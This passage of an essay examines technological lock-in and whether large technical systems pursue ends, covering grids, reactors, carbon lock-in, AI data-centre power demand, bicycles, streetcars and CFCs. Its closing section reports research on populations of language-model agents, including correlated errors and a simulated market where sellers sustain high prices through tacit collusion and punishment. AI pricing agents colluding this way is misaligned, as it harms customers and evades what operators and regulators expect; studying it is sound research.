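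Hossain's university presented the first study as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform (HKUST 2010). Sixty repetitions can't establish that. Even if they were independent, a market that failed one time in fifty would have about a 30 percent chance of getting through all sixty without a failure. More importantly, the participants hadn't spent months learning to use the inferior platform. The experiments are good evidence that a head start alone doesn't lock people in, but weaker evidence about standards that are hard to leave or hard to evaluate.

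Quality was harder to judge in an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second set into eight groups, each with its own download counts starting from zero.

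When visitors could see the counts, the gap between hits and flops was wider, and a song's success varied more from one group to another. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. One that ranked 26th among people who saw no counts came first in one group and 40th in another. Since the groups had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, small early differences must have grown, as they do in Arthur's model. But no one was locked in, because a visitor lost nothing by downloading an unpopular song.

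### Whether a locked-in standard pursues anything

A standard can survive changes that would ruin most products. Suppose that A leads by 121 in Arthur's model, and a fault then reduces its value to everyone by 5. Even S-types would get 5.1 more from A than from B, so everyone would keep choosing A. The market may look as though it is defending A, but it fails the adaptation test because buyers are doing the same as before even though the results are worse. If the fault reduced A's value by 15 instead, every buyer would choose B, and nothing in the model would make up for the loss or bring A back.

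Manufacturers carried QWERTY over from typebar machines to computers and phones, each time largely because their customers already knew it. QWERTY seems a harder case because its spread resembles a search for new means of survival. But if people stopped typing and dictated everything, nobody would look for another way to keep it in use.

People pursue compatibility, and they change their means when they have to. Spain, for example, runs some trains with wheels that adjust to the French gauge. The railway's managers intend this compatibility, but the gauge they inherited, which most of them never chose, is only a stable outcome, like Hayek's path through the wood.

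The same is true of the side of the road on Arthur's island. Swedes had driven on the left for generations, and in a 1955 referendum more than four in five voters rejected a change. The government still moved all traffic to the right overnight in September 1967. Each driver then had the same reason to keep right as they'd had to keep left the day before, and Sweden never went back.

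## Infrastructure that creates its own defenders and demand

Sweden could switch to driving on the right overnight partly because hardly anyone earned a living from driving on the left. Far more people have a stake in an electricity network. Its owners borrow heavily to build it, its engineers spend years learning to run it, and manufacturers choose their sites and machines to suit it. These people have reasons to keep the network running and to expand it, and many can.

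### How electric grids gained momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian who thought determinism best explains mature systems, based that view largely on the history of electric power. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares electrification in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), by the philosopher Daniel Little, summarises the book. The same inventions were available in Chicago, Berlin and London, but Chicago and Berlin came to rely on a few large power stations, while London had a great many small ones scattered across the city. Hughes traced the differences largely to politics, including how much autonomy local authorities had, and thought London's arrangement held back its industry.

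So politics shaped the early grids. In Victorian England, according to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, nervous small-town councils stopped electrification for many years. Hughes cited such episodes to argue against the idea that technology is an unstoppable force dragging a helpless society behind it.

Once a grid was large, it became much harder to redirect. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. Engineers had learned to approach problems in ways that suited the existing system, factories made specialised parts for it, and banks had invested in it. Universities trained the next engineers, and government agencies wrote rules around the equipment already in place. A town council could refuse a power station in 1885, but by 1930 a government that wanted a different kind of grid would have had to deal with all these organisations.

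Some of the pressure to grow was technical. *Momentum*, by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, points out that electricity companies gain from serving a wide area where people need power at different times of day. Suppose a 100-megawatt station runs at full output for six hours each evening, only to supply lighting. It produces 600 megawatt-hours a day out of a possible 2,400, so its load factor, the share of its capacity in use, is 25 percent. If a tramway and some factories then take 80 megawatts for ten hours during the day, output rises to 1,400 megawatt-hours and the load factor to 58 percent. The owner needs no new generators, so the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls by 57 percent. The owner can then cut prices, which attracts more customers until evening demand exceeds the station's capacity and a bigger station looks worthwhile.

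People in these systems look for ways around obstacles, as Hughes knew, so the physical metaphor of momentum is slightly misleading. He used the term "reverse salient" for a component that lags behind and holds back the rest of the system, such as an inefficient generator or an unreliable lamp. These bottlenecks attracted inventors, who often reached the same solution independently. Nobody had to coordinate them, because each could profit from removing the bottleneck.

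Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, also quote Hughes's description of large technical systems as "goal-seeking". The description clearly fits electricity supply, because operators start another generator when one fails. But the operators intend to supply electricity, and the owners usually intend the company to grow. In a 1987 essay quoted in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, Hughes wrote that technological systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum", and that their mass comes especially from the people and organisations committed to them.

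### When ends change to suit the means

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, used the term *reverse adaptation* for people adjusting their ends to match the means they have, rather than choosing a tool for what they already want, as is usually assumed. People who want to get about come to want a car, and then they need motorways and filling stations. An official at an American testing organisation described a similar change in schools, where teachers were saying they would stop requiring students to write if the college entrance tests didn't include writing.

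Winner thought the same reversal occurs in large organisations. A company may escape market discipline by buying its suppliers or signing long contracts, and may gain influence over its regulators. It can advertise to create the needs it serves, or publicise a threat or shortage that only its expansion would relieve. Winner accused American power companies of doing both in the 1970s, when they spent millions promoting luxury electric appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

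An organisation can also look for a new mission when it has finished the old one. After NASA landed people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies in space. According to Winner, the argument behind each proposal was that the country shouldn't break up such a capable organisation.

NASA's search for missions fits the definition of a pursued end better than anything in Arthur's model of competing technologies. When the moon landings no longer justified the agency's budget, its staff found other justifications. But its managers surely intended the agency to survive. Winner often writes as though a system decides such things, which obscures the role of the managers and lobbyists who make the decisions.

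His argument about who holds power is better. He says it matters little whether technical experts or anyone else are in charge, because any intelligent person in authority would have to make much the same decisions about the systems already in place. Suppose voters elect a minister who dislikes the power companies. If demand is about to exceed supply, the minister will probably still approve another power station to prevent blackouts. The minister intends the station to be built, but a different minister wouldn't have changed the outcome. The minister is in a similar position to the company chair who signs contracts for a plant she voted against.

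Winner offers this as a hypothesis about a growing tendency and doesn't say that every large system behaves this way. He suggests that researchers might test it by working out how much of the federal budget each picture explains, but doesn't attempt this himself. The calculation would be hard because, as Winner grants, human needs always depend partly on what is available, so a new need isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation.

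### Ellul's autonomous technique

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French writer Jacques Ellul made the more sweeping claim that "technique" had become autonomous and followed its own laws. He used the word to mean any method that people choose for its efficiency, including advertising and administration as well as machinery.

In Winner's reconstruction of Ellul's argument, people talk about happiness or justice but stop asking what these require, and put their effort into finding better means. They compare the means by efficiency, using measurements that detect little else. Choosing the most efficient method then becomes almost automatic, and the person choosing becomes, in Ellul's phrase, "a device for recording effects and results". Ellul's examples included electrical networks, which he thought could not stay separate for long because separation costs too much.

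London is hard for Ellul to explain, since its local authorities kept their separate electricity systems for decades. He could reply that he was right in the end, because Parliament created a board in 1926 to connect Britain's power stations, and a national grid was running by the mid-1930s. But that reply has the same weakness as the claim that every ban on a technology is only a delay, and it leaves out the politicians who had to pass the law.

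Ellul expected the state to end up coordinating every large system. Winner, who borrowed much from Ellul, thought the organisations running these systems would resist, since those strong enough to influence their regulators would also be strong enough to avoid a takeover.

Ellul thought that technique advances because existing methods make further methods possible, and that it isn't heading for any goal. A chapter of his *The Technological System* is titled "Causal Progression and Absence of Finality", where "finality" means purpose. If he was right, technique could be wholly out of human control and still pursue nothing. Winner's modest version of the thesis is therefore more useful here, because it at least predicts what an organisation will do when its old purpose disappears.

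### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a well-documented test of this theory. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat from its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite to slow the neutrons and a gas to carry the heat. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Today light-water reactors make up more than 80% of the world's operating reactors and about 90% of their capacity.

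Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explained light water's lead over rival reactor designs by increasing returns. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and invested heavily in light water. Its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and a reactor from the naval programme powered the Shippingport station in Pennsylvania from 1957. When electricity companies started buying reactors in large numbers, engineers had far more experience with light water than with its rivals, and each new order added to that lead.

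Cowan also reported that light water was considered inferior to other designs, but whether it was inferior is harder to establish. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors turn about 41 percent of their heat into electricity, compared with about 33 percent for a typical light-water reactor. But Dungeness B, the first of the British stations to start construction, was begun in 1965 and produced no electricity until 1983. A design that few people have built is likely to look better on paper than one whose faults are well known. Light water's naval head start is well established regardless of which design was best.

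The Navy wanted to power submarines, not to choose the world's civilian reactor, but others did want light water to win. To establish a market, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen complete power stations at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. The American government offered European buyers cheap loans and enriched fuel. *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism* (Héder, 2021) defines lock-in as the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a certain path. That definition fits the reactor business of the 1960s better than the word "accident" does.

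These companies soon had to defend the technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity demand grew much more slowly, building costs rose and opposition increased. The manufacturers needed orders to keep their factories busy, and universities were training nuclear engineers, but electricity companies cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered between 1975 and 1978. The industry's defenders found no new way to keep American orders coming. Electricity companies met demand with coal and gas instead, as one would expect if their aim was to supply power and reactors were only a means.

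### Carbon lock-in

The coal and gas stations had defenders too. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000), the management scholar Gregory Unruh argued that fossil fuels persist because technologies and institutions have grown together into a "techno-institutional complex". In electricity, regulators allowed companies to profit from new capacity, customers bought more appliances because power was cheap, and the growing demand justified more capacity. Each party had sensible reasons for what it did, but the resulting cycle made cleaner alternatives hard to introduce, even when they would have paid off over time.

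In 2016, Karen Seto and colleagues divided carbon lock-in into three types, based on infrastructure, institutions and habits. In their account, a power station locks in emissions mainly because it is expensive and lasts for decades, whether or not its builders wanted that effect. But institutional lock-in is often deliberate, because companies and politicians who benefit from existing rules work to keep them.

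In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 460 to 890 billion) from 2018 until the end of its life, if people used it as they had in the past and fitted nothing to cut the emissions. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that the world can still emit 170 billion tonnes while limiting warming to 1.5°C.

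The two figures can be roughly compared, although they have different starting dates. Fossil emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, so the total for 2018 to 2025 was at most eight times that, or about 305 billion. Subtracting all of it from the central estimate leaves 355 billion tonnes, about twice the remaining budget. Subtracting it from the lowest estimate leaves 155 billion tonnes, just within the budget. Neither result includes anything built since 2018.

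These emissions are committed only if the plants run as long as their predecessors did, and they can be closed earlier. Coal supplied about 40 percent of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. Sovacool and colleagues use British coal as an example of how large systems decline. They argue that Hughes's phases should continue past momentum, because mature systems are later reorganised, contested and sometimes abandoned. In *Transformations of large technical systems*, Geels similarly complains that most research on such systems ends at momentum and neglects how societies overcome it.

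Drax in Yorkshire, the largest British coal station, stayed open as policy turned against coal. Its owner converted four of the six generating units to burn wood pellets, with the help of public subsidies, and the station kept its turbines, its grid connection and much of its workforce. This is a clear case of finding a new means when the old one fails, but the end was the station's survival, which its owner intended. Nobody at Drax was trying to preserve the use of coal or the emission of carbon dioxide, which is only a side effect of generating power.

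Oil and coal producers are different because they sell the carbon itself. A mining company that loses customers at home can look for others abroad, so climate policy in one country may achieve less than its government hoped. But continued fuel sales are an end that these companies intend.

### Data centres and the power to run them

Companies building data centres for AI are now adding to this infrastructure quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they expected to invest a combined total of roughly $500 billion that year, much of it in data centres and the chips inside them.

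When one source of power isn't available, these companies quickly find another. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected a plan to let Amazon's data centres take 480 megawatts directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant instead of 300. Seven months later, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, announced a contract for up to 1,920 megawatts until 2042, to be delivered over the public grid. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI wanted to start its computers before the grid could fully supply them, so it brought in gas turbines. Local votes have stopped some projects, but a developer can often try another county.

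This is pursuit by any reasonable standard, but the companies intend to get the power, and the utilities intend to sell it. American regulators usually let a utility earn a set return on the money its shareholders put into new equipment. If a utility builds $3 billion of gas plants, pays for half with shareholders' money and may earn 10 percent on that half, the plants add $150 million to its profit in the first year. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such rules can encourage a company to invest in more equipment than it needs. A utility's managers would therefore have reason to welcome a large new customer even if they thought AI was a fad.

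The consequences that nobody seems to want come from contracts of different lengths. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants, totalling about 2,260 megawatts, largely to serve a Meta data centre. Meta agreed to pay for power for 15 years, but gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. Two months later Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $27 billion venture to finance the site, with most of the money coming from Blue Owl's investors. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though it can extend the lease and has guaranteed investors some compensation if it leaves and the buildings are worth too little. The chips inside are likely to be out of date within about six years.

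Each party has limited its own risk fairly sensibly. Meta has kept the option to leave, its investors have a guarantee, and Entergy has a long-term customer. But if Meta leaves after 15 years, Louisiana will still have the gas plants, and another large customer or ordinary households will have to pay the plants' remaining costs.

Households elsewhere are already paying for expected growth. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for later years. The price per megawatt-day rose from about $29 for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and reached $333 for 2027–28, when a price cap kept it from going higher. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26, or 63 percent, to existing and forecast data centres. The higher electricity bills are a side effect that no company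 building a data centre intended, and they would fall if enough new supply were added or the forecast data centres weren't built.

Much of this depends on forecasts, and Berkeley's highest projection for 2028 is almost twice its lowest. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who remarked that the belief that technology drives history has real consequences, whether or not it is true. An electricity company that expects AI to need a lot of power will build plants for it, and then has a reason to make the forecast come true. Data-centre owners are in the same position. An idle chip costs them almost as much as a busy one, so they gain by selling AI services cheaply to fill spare capacity, as the early power stations did by finding daytime customers.

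Reverse adaptation therefore predicts that if AI data centres need less power in the 2030s than utilities now expect, the utilities will look for other large customers, promote new uses of electricity or ask regulators to charge households more before they close new gas plants early. Utilities have promoted new uses of electricity before. In 1956 General Electric and Westinghouse joined hundreds of electricity companies in the "Live Better Electrically" campaign, which urged Americans to buy all-electric homes. When demand fell short in the 1970s, however, utilities gave up and cancelled reactors. Most of those reactors were unfinished or existed only on paper, so their owners could still avoid much of the expense. A utility with finished gas plants would have less to save by closing them.

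## How social groups settle and reopen a technology

The cancelled American reactors show that even a technology with powerful defenders can lose. This is consistent with the social constructivist view that an established technology rests on a settlement among particular groups of people, and that it looks inevitable largely because those who lost the dispute have stopped arguing.

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took their method from the sociology of science. Some sociologists explained true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, so they wouldn't say that physicists came to believe in X-rays simply because X-rays exist. Under the same rule, a historian of technology can't say that one kind of bicycle won because it was the best. People disagreed about what a good bicycle was, and the historian has to explain how they stopped disagreeing.

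### How the bicycle got its shape

The historian first identifies the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who see the same meaning in the machine. In the 1870s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its riders were mostly well-off young men who wanted sport. Women by custom did not ride it, though they could ride tricycles. Pinch and Bijker also count the anti-cyclists as a relevant group, some of whom threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels.

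These groups wanted different designs because they interpreted the same object differently. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretive flexibility*. John Dunlop promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, a nuisance on the newer bicycles with small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high-wheeled bicycles didn't regard vibration as a problem. Many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads and to be hard to keep inflated. The public thought it looked ridiculous.

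A dispute reaches *closure* when the groups no longer see a problem. Sometimes people try to close one by claiming that the problem is solved. The makers of the Facile, a high-wheeler with a slightly smaller wheel, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat dangerously high and far forward. Groups can also accept a technology as the solution to a different problem, which Pinch and Bijker call closure by redefinition of the problem. Dunlop offered the air tyre as an answer to vibration, but sporting cyclists accepted it as a way to go faster. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racing track, until it beat every rival, and soon no serious racer used anything else.

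By their reckoning, the design of the modern bicycle took nineteen years to settle. In 1879, "safety bicycle" could mean any of several odd-looking machines. By 1898, everyone took for granted that it meant a bicycle with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

Pinch and Bijker rightly point out that nothing forced people to care most about speed, and that a racing track is a poor test of a bicycle for ordinary roads. But once cyclists cared about speed, agreeing that solid tyres were faster would not have made them faster. This supports van de Poel's complaint that the model gives too little weight to technical feasibility.

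A settled design can also be reopened when a new group appears. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) applies the method to a later change. In the 1970s, Californians began racing old fat-tyred bicycles down hillsides, which made vibration a problem again, and manufacturers eventually sold them purpose-built bicycles with suspension. Hirschberger describes a similar reopening in Vancouver. The city's 1988 plan mixed cyclists with the traffic on main roads, but planners later built separate lanes after they recognised a "near market" of people who might take up cycling.

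### The case of the American streetcar

Arthur explained lock-in by the order in which buyers happen to arrive. A constructivist assumes instead that if a technology now seems necessary, some groups must have won an argument about it. Those groups probably wanted something like the result, so a historian should look for them before deciding that nobody intended it. This approach suits light-water reactors, since General Electric and Westinghouse deliberately sold power stations at a loss. The disappearance of American streetcars is a better test, because General Motors has often been blamed for it.

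In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer on the staff of a US Senate subcommittee, accused General Motors of destroying the country's electric streetcars to sell more buses and cars. From 1936 the holding company National City Lines had bought transit firms in dozens of cities, usually replacing their streetcars with buses. Its investors included General Motors, Firestone and Standard Oil of California. In 1949 a federal jury convicted General Motors and others of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to these firms, and General Motors paid a $5,000 fine. The jury acquitted the defendants of conspiring to take control of the transit firms.

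So somebody did intend to replace streetcars with buses in those cities, but streetcar companies had been in trouble long before 1936. Their contracts with city governments often fixed the fare at five cents. Consumer prices doubled between 1914 and 1920, and by 1919 so many companies were failing that President Wilson appointed a commission to investigate. Many also had to pave and repair the street around their tracks, which gave drivers a smooth road at the companies' expense. Registered cars rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, and they slowed the streetcars. Los Angeles banned daytime parking downtown in April 1920 to keep traffic moving, but shopkeepers and drivers got the ban cut back within weeks.

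Cities where National City Lines owned nothing lost their streetcars too. Detroit and Chicago, which ran theirs as public services, closed their last lines in 1956 and 1958. Paris had given up its trams by 1938 and London by 1952. Most historians of the subject therefore think General Motors at most hastened a decline that had other causes. The economist David St. Clair argued in 1986 that modern streetcars were still cheaper to run than motor buses on busy routes, so General Motors may have made a real difference in some cities.

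The historian Peter Norton found better evidence for the constructivists in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). When cars first became common, many city people thought of streets as places to walk and play, and of drivers as intruders. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local vote on fitting every car with a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the measure and defeated it. Motoring groups then set out to change what people thought streets were for. They helped to popularise "jaywalker", an insult for people who crossed wherever they liked. Los Angeles adopted rules in 1925 that confined pedestrians to crossings. Other cities copied them, and the perceived problem shifted from cars killing pedestrians to pedestrians getting in the way of cars.

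Most of the groups that contributed to the streetcars' disappearance wanted something else. City councils wanted cheap fares for their voters, and motor clubs wanted room to drive. General Motors came closest to wanting the streetcars gone, but most streetcars would probably have disappeared without its help. The constructivists' advice to look for the groups behind an outcome is still sound, because only an examination of these groups could show that their combined intentions don't account for the result.

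### People who never joined the argument

Passengers who relied on the streetcar and couldn't afford a car lost a lot, but they had no group like the motor clubs to represent them. Winner, who wrote about reverse adaptation, objected in 1993 that constructivists overlook such people. The constructivist method begins with the groups that took part in a dispute, so it may miss anyone who had no part in it. It also tends to stop at closure, just when a technology starts to change how people live.

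Constructivists' own instructions partly support the first complaint. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* counts a group as relevant when its members explicitly give the object a meaning, and researchers find groups by looking for people who mention the object in the same way. They could easily miss people who left no record. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman (2002) tried to repair the method with ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations, which deal more directly with unequal power.

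According to *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, Wiebe Bijker's answer was the "technological frame", roughly the shared goals, theories and habits through which a group approaches an object. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* argues that such concepts help reveal which decisions never reach the agenda. They can, but only if a researcher first suspects that someone has been left out. Pinch and Bijker could easily see that women cyclists mattered, because manufacturers were already designing bicycles to sell to them.

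Winner's best-known example of a technology's lasting effects, from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), is a set of some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, supposedly had them built too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, would then have had trouble reaching his park at Jones Beach.

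In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro relied on two interviews, held decades after the event, with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier evidence for the motive. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, higher bridges would have cost much more, and people could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes.

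The ban on buses doesn't settle the matter. Caro also reports that Shapiro recalled Moses thinking a law was much easier to change than a bridge. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared the original bridges on the road towards Jones Beach with those on other parkways around New York, and found that the Jones Beach bridges were about a foot lower on average. This makes the story more plausible but doesn't prove Moses's motive. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges denied setting out to disprove Winner's account.

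If Caro was right, somebody intended the bridges to exclude people and kept quiet about it. Even if he was wrong, a standard parkway rule kept out anyone who came by bus, whether or not its makers had considered those people. Poorer families also stayed away for other reasons. Moses himself complained in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was sending them to Coney Island instead, so higher bridges alone might have changed little.

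### Undoing a settlement

If groups can settle a technology, they should sometimes be able to reopen it. Sweden's change to driving on the right is a clear example. Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made it hard for drivers keeping left to see past the vehicle in front. In 1963 Parliament overrode the 1955 referendum vote against the change, and a state commission organised the switch. Early on 3 September 1967 the authorities kept most traffic off the roads. The remaining drivers crossed to the right at ten to five, waited, and set off again at five o'clock.

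Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor (then about $15) for each Swede. Workers moved or replaced some 360,000 road signs, and bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side. Stockholm closed most of its remaining tram lines rather than convert them. A voluntary campaign would have been useless, since anyone who changed sides before the others would have driven into oncoming traffic. The government could move everyone at once, and it had good reason not to wait because the number of cars was growing quickly.

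No government could order the whole world to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later agreed that rich countries would stop making nearly all of them by 1996.

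A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so they had little reason to stay out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries convert their factories. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the controls would cost Americans about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. By those estimates, the United States had no reason to wait for its rivals, unlike the company boards in Critch's production web.

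After CFCs were banned, manufacturers found other gases to keep refrigerators working. Their aim was cooling, and thinning the ozone layer was a side effect that nobody tried to preserve. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. The ban also has to be enforced. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had apparently gone back to using it to save money. Emissions soon fell again.

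In November 2026, American voters voted on a much younger technology, the data centre. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict the building of data centres. Voters went against the data centres in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Some measures in other states were only advisory.

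Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organisers had been fighting data centres for years. A study that began with the groups whose objections had already stopped projects might have overlooked these organisers, much as Winner feared.

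Each community decided for itself and gave up whatever jobs and tax revenue a data centre would have brought. Opting out was easy because most of these places were refusing something nobody had built yet. Ohio's more than 200 existing data centres can keep operating. The bans may also have little effect on electricity bills, since Ohio shares PJM's capacity prices with the rest of the region. Developers can still choose from most of Ohio's more than 2,000 municipalities and townships. A statewide rule would be harder to avoid, and Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. If the votes have reopened the matter, total construction should fall over the next few years, not just move elsewhere.

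### Close up and from a distance

Dafoe suggested that determinists and constructivists disagree partly because they work at different scales, and the bicycle is a good example. Pinch and Bijker followed the arguments of riders and engineers over two decades and found many ways the design could have gone, but anyone comparing industrial countries in 1900 would have seen much the same bicycle in all of them. Pinch and Bijker can explain how the air tyre won over sporting cyclists, but explaining why no country went on riding penny-farthings would take another kind of study. Constructivists also tend to study disputes, where people are most likely to have had a choice.

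Comparing streetcars across countries leaves more room for choice. Streetcars declined in many countries as people bought cars, but Melbourne and many German and Swiss cities kept theirs even though their residents bought cars too.

The ozone treaty eventually covered every country, and its main result was the one its negotiators wanted, which makes it the hardest case for the view that choice disappears at large scales. Hughes thought that older systems gain momentum, but manufacturers had been using CFCs for more than fifty years, so age doesn't explain the difference either. The treaty and the Swedish parliament's decision both applied to nearly everyone who could have undone them. The Swedish change lasted even though most voters had opposed it. The Ohio towns that banned data centres got the result they voted for, but they have no say over what the next county builds.

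## Collective outcomes among interacting AI agents

In experiments with groups of AI agents, researchers can carry out the adaptation test, which means checking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. They can copy a group partway through a run, change one thing in the copy and see what happens. They also know exactly which goals they gave the agents, because they wrote the instructions, whereas historians have to infer from old records what motor clubs and city councils wanted.

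### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, with each group made up of copies of a single large language model. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five turns, and their instructions didn't mention a group.

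With each of the four models, the whole group ended up using one letter. Groups using three of the models took about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable.

A simpler game with only two letters, Q and M, helps to explain this. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time on their first turn and about 56 percent by their third, and groups came to favour it. The shift comes from how the model responds to failure. An agent that has played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, goes back to M 85 percent of the time. An agent that has failed with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45 percent of the time. So the group's bias comes from the individual model, but testing a fresh copy with no memories would not reveal it.

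Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. The rest of the group switched once these agents made up a large enough share of it, which ranged from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any such agents. The agents change letters to match their partners, but nothing in the group works to keep a particular letter in use. The convention is a stable outcome, like the side of the road that drivers keep to on Arthur's island.

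Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have reproduced a known result from descriptions of such games in their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that a model that recognised the game still couldn't predict which letter would win. They also asked several models how many opponents they faced, and every answer was one. This answers most of the objection, but the result still depends heavily on the models' tendency to repeat whatever worked last time, which may well come from training.

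### Agents that fail together

Copies of one model also share its mistakes. Suppose a firm has three AI agents check every invoice, and each agent misses one false invoice in ten. If their errors were unrelated, only one false invoice in a thousand would get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, one in ten gets through, and the agents' agreement looks like confirmation that the invoice is genuine.

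Mixing models from different companies provides limited protection against shared errors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If errors were random, two wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which firms are most likely to use for important work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) add in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents working together can reinforce each other's errors, so testing each agent separately doesn't establish that the group is safe.

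Shared errors of this kind are only an unintended effect. If the firm replaced one of its agents with a human bookkeeper, the other two wouldn't look for a new way to let false invoices through.

### How punishment keeps prices high

Prices are a harder case because sellers can respond to their rivals. Shops that never talk to each other can still keep prices high if each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

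Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives figures for a simulated market with four sellers. The competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, is 1.33, and each seller then earns 0.08 per period. If all four charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. A seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Over three periods, that seller's profit depends on how the others react:

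Nobody cuts: 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60

One seller cuts and the others do nothing: 0.34 + 0.34 + 0.34 = 1.02

One seller cuts, then all charge 1.33 for two periods: 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50

Cutting the price is very tempting if nobody responds, but two periods of retaliation make it a mistake. One period wouldn't quite be enough, since the seller would still end up with 0.62.

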